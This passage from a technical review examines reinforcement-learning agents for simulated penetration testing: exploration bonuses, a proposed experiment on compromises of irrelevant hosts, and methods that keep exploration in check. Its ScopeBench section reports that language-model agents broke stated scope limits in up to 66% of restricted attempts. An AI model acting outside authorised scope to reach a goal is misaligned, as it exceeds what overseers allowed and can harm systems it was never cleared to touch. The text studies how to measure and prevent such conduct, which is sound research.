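If all four attackers reached every goal, they collected the same positive rewards, and the trained attacker took about 416 fewer unrewarded steps than breadth-first search. It did almost as well on unseen networks as on its training networks, where it averaged −288. A small penalty per step can therefore train an attacker to take fewer unrewarded steps, even on new networks. However, the search methods are weak baselines because they have no way of selecting the steps that matter.

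Every host in this simulation is part of the objective, so the unneeded steps are mostly detours while attacking a relevant host, along with failed attempts, which also count as steps. The developers didn't test an exploration bonus, so it is unknown whether one would have brought back some of the unneeded steps.

An older paper, *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning*, compared an agent that used visit counts to choose its actions with one that occasionally chose at random. On a multi-site network, the agent with counts succeeded in 97% of 30 test runs, and the other agent succeeded in all 30. The highest reward was 15 for both. Since actions incur penalties that lower the reward, their best attacks were about equally direct. But the counts were never part of the first agent's reward, and the results don't list the hosts that either agent compromised.

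### Counting forbidden actions separately from success

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) measures whether agents built on language models stay within the limits of a test. It has 30 tasks in which the agent has to find a hidden piece of text, called a flag, on a web application. Each agent attempted every task without restrictions and again with a statement of what was out of scope. With the restrictions in place, an agent could reach the flag only by breaking them, so any agent that found it had gone out of scope.

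An agent can also break the rules without finding the flag, so Caldwell and colleagues had another language model read the full record of each failed attempt. A forbidden action counted even if it produced an error. This check found 331 attempts with violations that checking only for the flag would have missed. In a human audit, it missed none of 36 violations, though it sometimes flagged harmless behaviour.

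Across eight models, the flag alone revealed violations in 4% to 32% of the restricted attempts, and with the second check the range was 13% to 66%. Stronger models didn't necessarily go out of scope more often. Opus-4-8 solved 10 percentage points more of the unrestricted attempts than sonnet-4-6 and stayed in scope 36 points more often. These violation rates are probably higher than in ordinary tests, because the tasks offered no permitted way to succeed.

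Caldwell and colleagues didn't test exploration bonuses. Their agents had a different reason to cross a boundary, because crossing was the only way to reach the goal. An experiment on bonuses therefore needs a comparison group of agents without a bonus, or researchers could mistake this kind of violation for an effect of the bonus. It should also count forbidden attempts that fail, as *ScopeBench* does.

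### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would give agents no reason to attack irrelevant hosts except the bonus. Each target might be worth 100, while discovering or compromising any other host would earn nothing and every action would subtract 1. Researchers would have to change the default rewards in many simulators. For example, StochNASim multiplies a discovery reward by the number of new hosts a scan finds (Simon, Libin and Mees), so they would have to set that reward to zero.

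NetSecGame's data-theft scenario, which Ondřej Lukáš and colleagues used, already rewards only success. It has two subnets of five hosts each, and the agent starts on a random machine in the client subnet. Most of the other client machines should be irrelevant to the theft, which makes the scenario a convenient small test.

For an experiment to test this effect, the irrelevant hosts must also be vulnerable. *Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Penetration Testing* (2024) describes small networks padded with hosts that run no services. An agent can waste scans on these hosts but can't break into them, so they wouldn't show whether a bonus leads it to compromise irrelevant hosts.

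Researchers would train four groups of agents on identical networks for the same number of steps.

| Group | Reward during training | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | Task reward only | Measures ordinary search and mistakes |
| Constant bonus | Task reward plus a bonus with a fixed weight | Measures the effect of a bonus that stays on |
| Annealed bonus | Task reward plus a bonus whose weight falls to zero before training ends | Shows whether detours outlast the bonus |
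| Foothold reward | Task reward plus a fixed payment for every host compromised | Checks that the experiment can detect a known incentive |

The foothold group is based on Yang and Liu's experiment. If even these agents don't appear to compromise more irrelevant hosts, the foothold reward is too small or the measurement isn't sensitive enough.

The bonus groups should cover at least a lifetime count per host, an episodic count and a curiosity module, because the incentive fades at a different rate under each. They should also cover several weights, because a bonus can be too small to make compromising a worthless host worthwhile, as it was below about 4.1 in the earlier detour example. If the number of irrelevant hosts compromised rises with the weight, that is much stronger evidence that the bonus is the cause than a difference at only one weight.

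After training, researchers would freeze the policies, switch off the bonus and test every agent on the same networks. They could measure unnecessary compromises in each episode as

$$E = |C| - \min_{S \subseteq C} |S|$$

where $C$ is the set of hosts the agent compromised, and the minimum covers only those subsets $S$ that would have been enough to compromise the same targets. Suppose the agent takes an internet-facing server, one ordinary computer and two targets, and could have reached both targets directly from the server. It compromised four hosts and needed three, so $E = 1$. If it compromises two equivalent gateways when one would do, $E$ is also 1, whichever gateway it used. An agent that alternates between them in different episodes adds nothing to the total.

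Researchers should count the off-objective hosts an agent touches separately from those it compromises, since scanning a host may be the easiest way to rule it out. They should record how many of these hosts the agent scans and how many it tries to exploit, including failed attempts. Scans of a whole subnet should be recorded separately because each one touches many hosts at once. Researchers could also place a few hosts out of scope and count every action the agent takes against them. The simulator only needs to label these hosts, and the label may or may not be visible to the agent.

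The number of training runs depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $\delta$ hosts at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. In the study by Li and colleagues, the agent with neither curiosity nor soft Q-learning had a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, or 0.8 of a node. With that much variation, detecting a difference of one host takes about 10 runs per group, and detecting half a host takes about 40. The speed of NASimJax, which Simon, Carrasquel and colleagues built to run on graphics processors, would make the larger number practical.

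Differences in skill could still distort the result. An agent that rarely gets past the first subnet may compromise few irrelevant hosts because it can't reach them. On the power network, agents that learned better held more nodes even when the improvement had nothing to do with novelty. The networks should therefore be small enough for agents without a bonus to learn. Researchers should report success rates alongside the host counts and compare agents at points in training when their success rates are equal.

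The experiment should include both fixed and changing networks. *Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Penetration Testing* reports that agents trained on a single scenario memorized their attack and skipped scanning. A well-trained agent therefore has no need to search a fixed network, and any irrelevant host it compromises there is wasted effort. Changing networks require some searching, so the number of irrelevant hosts compromised is informative only when compared with the group without a bonus.

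If agents with a constant bonus compromise more irrelevant hosts but agents with an annealed bonus don't, the effect depends on leaving the bonus on. If both groups compromise more, the agents learned a behavior that the last part of training didn't remove. If only scans increase, the bonus changes how agents search without making them break into more hosts. If only the foothold group compromises more irrelevant hosts, the bonuses tested are too weak at those weights to have an effect, at least on networks of that kind.

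## Designs that explore without paying for irrelevant hosts

If a constant bonus does draw agents to irrelevant hosts, the simplest remedy is annealing, which switches the bonus off before training ends. Other designs keep the bonus but change which policy learns from it, when it applies, or which hosts can trigger it. Researchers have tested these designs on grid worlds, video games, simulated robots and mathematics problems. Nobody seems to have tested them on attack simulators, so their effects on a network have to be inferred from how they work.

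### Separate policies for exploring and acting

In *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration*, Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2021) train two policies at once. The exploring policy chooses every action during training and learns from the task reward plus the bonus. The other policy, which the developer keeps, learns from the same actions using only the task reward.

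In the earlier detour example, with the target five steps ahead, the detour lowers the acting policy's return by 14.9, of which 3.7 comes from action costs and 11.2 from delay. Raising the bonus doesn't change this loss, so the acting policy never gains by taking the detour.

One of the test tasks resembles a network with irrelevant hosts. The agent walks down a hallway to a goal, and there are as many empty cells beyond the goal as before it. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 1 more for every ten steps it stays there, so exploring the cells beyond it wastes time. The table shows scores averaged over all of training, from five runs of an actor-critic algorithm (a simpler relative of PPO).

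| Agent | Goal 10 cells away | 20 cells | 30 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Count-based bonus, one policy | 0.85 | 0.55 | −0.06 |
| Count-based bonus, separate policies | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| Curiosity module, one policy | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Curiosity module, separate policies | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.97 |

Separation raised the score in four of the six comparisons. But in the longest hallway, the agent with no bonus beat both count-based agents. The scores don't show how often an agent walked past the goal, because many agents also lost points by stepping back and forth between the goal and the cell before it.

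The version built on deep Q-networks, the algorithm behind several attack agents, failed in every hallway. Schäfer and colleagues think the two policies become too different. The acting policy can only learn from the exploring policy's actions, and if those are mostly attacks on office computers, they may rarely include the direct attack. The actor-critic version corrects for the difference between the policies by weighting each recorded action by the ratio of their probabilities. If the acting policy would choose an action 90% of the time and the exploring policy chose it 3% of the time, that sample counts 30 times, and such large weights make learning erratic.

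Adding a penalty for differences between the exploring and acting policies made the results steadier. On a network, applying this penalty to the explorer would be fairly safe, but applying it to the acting policy could pull that policy towards the explorer and bring back the detours.

Parisi, Tateo and colleagues (2022), in *Long-Term Visitation Value for Deep Exploration in Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, separate two value estimates instead. During training, the agent chooses the action with the highest

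$$Q(s,a) + \kappa\, U_W(s,a)$$

where $Q$ comes from the task reward alone, $U_W$ measures how much unexplored territory the action leads towards, and $\kappa$ is a weight. In tests, the agent uses only $Q$. This extends the upper-confidence-bound rule described earlier, which considers only how often the agent has tried the action itself. Here, an agent on a thoroughly explored server can still head for an unexplored subnet several steps away.

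The exploration estimate can also have a higher discount factor than $Q$, so that it accounts for bonuses far in the future while $Q$ still penalizes delays in reaching a nearby target.

In one test of Parisi and colleagues' agents, a taxi earned 1, 3 or 15 for delivering one, two or three passengers, and the episode ended as soon as the taxi reached the destination. The agents learned to deliver all three when all estimates started at zero. An agent with a count-based bonus in its reward did so only in some runs with longer episodes. These agents kept an exact table of states, which is impossible on a large network, so applying them there would require pseudo-counts or something similar.

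Neither design reduces detours during training, and using separate policies for exploration and exploitation can increase them. In *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Whitney, Bloesch and colleagues (2021) gave agents 20 episodes of skilled play on a grid of 1,600 cells and then let them continue learning. An agent with separate policies performed as well in tests as one with no bonus, but while collecting data it explored far more than an agent with an ordinary bonus.

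Their agent chooses actions in proportion to the product of the two policies' probabilities. Suppose it can attack either the target or an office computer. If the task policy gives these options probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the exploring policy gives them 5% and 95%, the agent attacks the office computer about 68% of the time during training. On a live network, separating the two policies would therefore not protect irrelevant hosts until training ended.

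### Passing on only the best attacks

The acting policy can also learn from selected results from the explorer. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (Punjwani and Goldblum, 2026) does this with language models solving mathematics problems. Explorer models receive a random-network bonus only for correct solutions, because a bonus for every attempt rewarded novel nonsense. The program keeps the shortest acceptable correct solution to each problem and trains a separate student model on up to 500 of them per round. The student then practises without a bonus.

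For a small model, the average score on five benchmarks was 45.6% after ordinary reinforcement learning, 45.1% with the bonus added directly, and 51.8% with separate explorers over several rounds. On the benchmark used to test the filter, a student that learned from unfiltered solutions scored slightly lower than a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

The equivalent on generated networks would be to keep the shortest successful attack on each one. Even if 80% of the explorer's successful attacks included a detour, a set of 16 independent successes would contain at least one direct attack about 97% of the time. The filter can still keep an attack with a detour, because a lucky one can be shorter than a direct attack that needed several tries at an unreliable exploit. It also works only if some attacks succeed. The small model already scored 43.4% before this training, while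 an untrained attack agent may never reach a target on a large network.

*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) finds the first successes by search, without training a policy to explore. Many copies of the environment run in parallel, each taking random actions for a few steps. The program picks the copy with the highest task reward so far, breaks ties by novelty, and restarts failed copies from that point. An agent then learns from the best routes, starting near the end of a route and gradually moving back to the beginning. On hard video games, the search found high-scoring routes with about a tenth of the experience that agents with bonuses needed.

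Attack simulators should suit this method, since a program can save and restore a simulated network. But the selection rule would conflict with action costs. It would rank a copy that has just scanned a host, at a cost of 1, above a copy that has broken into it, at a cost of 3, before novelty was considered. The designer would have to leave costs out of the search and add them back afterwards to help the agent drop any detours in the routes it learns from.

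The method also lets the designer decide what counts as failure. If attacking an out-of-scope host counted, the search would abandon any branch that did so, and no saved route would include such an attack. The agent that learns from those routes could still find a shortcut through an out-of-scope host on its own.

### A bonus that can't lower the task reward

*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* keeps the bonus in the reward but limits its influence. Its goal is the policy $\pi$ that solves

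$$\max_{\pi} J_{E+I}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_E(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J_E(\pi')$$

where $J_E$ is the expected total task reward and $J_{E+I}$ also includes the bonus. The policy may collect bonuses only if it still earns the best possible task reward.

Since nobody knows the best possible task reward in advance, the algorithm trains a second policy for the task alone and uses it for comparison. It multiplies the task reward by $1+\alpha$. When the policy with the bonus earns less task reward than the other, $\alpha$ rises, and when it earns more, $\alpha$ falls. If a detour adds $B$ in bonuses and loses $L$ in task reward, it is worthwhile only when

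$$B > (1+\alpha)L$$

With a bonus of 20 in the detour example, $B$ is 18 and $L$ is 14.9. The detour is worthwhile when $\alpha$ is 0 but not when $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.21.

If the detour loses no task reward, as when actions carry no penalty and future rewards are not discounted, $L$ is 0 and no value of $\alpha$ can discourage it. The constraint then favours detours. Among the policies that earn the most task reward, the formula selects the one with the largest bonus, which may be the one that breaks into the most unfamiliar hosts before taking the last target.

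Action costs would close this gap because every detour would reduce the task reward. A side-effect penalty could too, but it would also apply to the targets. However, action costs could make the algorithm suppress exploration too early. Before either policy has found a target, the task-only policy can learn to choose the lowest-cost actions, while the exploring policy incurs higher costs by trying more exploits. The exploring policy then earns less task reward, so $\alpha$ rises when the bonus is most needed.

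The evidence from games is good. Across 61 Atari games, *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* reports that its method had a 65% chance of beating an agent trained on the task reward alone, compared with 49% for an ordinary random-network bonus. The weight on the exploration bonus changed very differently from game to game, and in some games exploration became more important late in training, which a fixed annealing schedule would miss.

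The same experiments tested Schäfer and colleagues' separate policies, adapted to the random-network bonus. On the games where a bonus helps most, this version averaged 1.5 on a scale relative to plain PPO, compared with 436 for the constrained method and 427 for an ordinary bonus with rescaled task rewards. The last two averages are very uncertain, but the separate policies clearly lost most of the benefit of exploring. The constrained method's gains were less consistent when it used the curiosity module, the bonus that Zhou and colleagues and Li and colleagues gave their attack agents.

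*CIM* (Zheng, Ma and Wang, 2022) uses a related constraint. The policy's task reward must reach a threshold, which the program sets by multiplying the previous task reward by a number above 1. This works when rewards are 0 or positive, but on a network with action costs, early totals are negative. If an agent scored −1,395, like the random agent on NASim's 16-host benchmark, a multiplier of 1.1 would set the threshold at about −1,535. The agent would already be above it, so the constraint would have no effect until the agent's total became positive.

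### Leaving forbidden hosts out of the bonus

Zheng and colleagues also narrow what counts as new. In one of their tasks, a simulated four-legged robot has to move 10 metres forward. Its state contains 113 numbers, but the bonus uses only its position and speed along the forward axis, and ignores backward movement. Their full method was the only one that consistently solved all three simulated-robot tasks. Adding the same restriction to other bonuses helped in some cases, but the curiosity module still failed on the four-legged robot task.

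For a penetration test, the designer could exclude out-of-scope hosts from the bonus. However, deleting their entries from the observation used to compute the bonus can still leave some reward in place. Suppose a scan from a forbidden server can reveal its neighbours only when the agent controls that server. If the curiosity module's input doesn't include whether the agent controls the server, the module can't predict the result. If the agent controls it half the time, the squared error stays at 0.25 for each machine the scan might reveal, however long training lasts.

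Withholding the bonus from every action aimed at the server solves that problem. The agent still has an indirect incentive to target the server, because it earns bonuses for the permitted machines behind it and may have to go through the server to reach them.

Removing a bonus also doesn't prevent an agent from using forbidden hosts. Suppose one route to a target worth 100 takes five steps over permitted hosts, and another takes three steps through the forbidden server. Ignoring action costs, at a discount factor of 0.9 the first route is worth 59.0 and the second 72.9, so the agent prefers the forbidden route even without a bonus. The agents in *ScopeBench* also went out of scope without a bonus.

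A designer can rule out an action only by removing it from the agent's choices, as Yang and Liu did in CAGE for actions whose preconditions weren't met. A block on out-of-scope actions would need to cover subnet scans as well as actions on single hosts. Constrained reinforcement learning, which limits the expected total of a separate cost, is weaker protection because an agent can underestimate that cost. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) addresses this problem.

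### Weighting novelty by relevance

Scope doesn't help with hosts that are permitted but useless, so the bonus would need some estimate of relevance. Quadros, Silva and Alves (2025), in *LLM-Driven Intrinsic Motivation for Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning*, get such an estimate from a language model. At every step, the program describes what the agent can see and asks the model to rate, from 0 to 10, how much the new state helps with the goal. The agent's reward is the task reward plus a weighted sum of a novelty bonus and this rating.

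Because the program adds the rating to the novelty bonus, an irrelevant state still earns its full bonus. Multiplying the two would shrink the bonus for states with low ratings. The table assumes a novelty bonus of $10/\sqrt{n}$, as in the detour example, and made-up ratings of 1 for an office computer and 8 for a database server. Both weights in the sum are 1, and the product is divided by 10.

| Compromise | Novelty bonus | Rating | Sum | Product |
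|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office computer, first time | 10 | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| Office computer, 100th time | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Database server, first time | 10 | 8 | 18 | 8 |

When no target is visible, the detour in the earlier example needs a bonus of about 4.1. Only the sum, not the product, makes the first attack on the office computer worthwhile.

The rating in the sum also doesn't shrink with repetition, so an agent could keep collecting it by staying in a state that looks promising. On a network, the observation would still include the database server at every later step, and the agent might earn a high rating for doing nothing useful. Potential-based shaping would avoid this by rewarding changes in the rating instead of the rating itself.

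The experiment is too small to show whether the ratings help. Quadros and colleagues used one maze, in which the agent must find a key and unlock a door, and trained each version three times. Agents with both bonuses reached an average reward of about 0.3 to 0.4, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 for novelty alone. But one run in each group failed almost completely, and the best run used novelty alone.

### What the designer can know in advance

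A designer who restricts a robot's bonus to forward movement already knows the direction of the goal. Before a penetration test, perhaps no one knows which hosts lead to the target, and finding out is part of the test. A host's value doesn't reliably show whether it leads to the target, because a host on the path may have no value of its own.

If the designer rates a useless host too highly, the agent gets roughly the ordinary bonus for it, but rating a stepping stone at zero removes the bonus exactly where the agent needed help. A cautious designer would therefore give every permitted host some minimum weight, which keeps part of the incentive to attack irrelevant ones.

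The designer of a simulator has the whole network map and could give a bonus only for hosts on a route to a target. If the agent trained on one fixed network, this bonus would nearly reveal the route. If it trained on many generated networks, it would learn how often each kind of host is relevant. For example, if two in every 15 similar-looking hosts were relevant, attacking one at random would earn about 13% of the full bonus on average. A client's network may be arranged differently, so those frequencies may not hold there.

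The authorised scope is much easier to handle, because the tester and client agree on it before the test begins. If they define it by network address, a program can check each host as soon as the agent discovers it, even on a network nobody has mapped. The program can run outside the policy and discard forbidden actions, so it doesn't depend on what the agent learned.

The agent still needs to train with the filter on. A policy trained without it may have learned a route through a host that is out of scope in the real test, and could keep choosing actions that the filter rejects until the test ends. Training would have to put different hosts out of scope on different networks and show the agent which ones they are.
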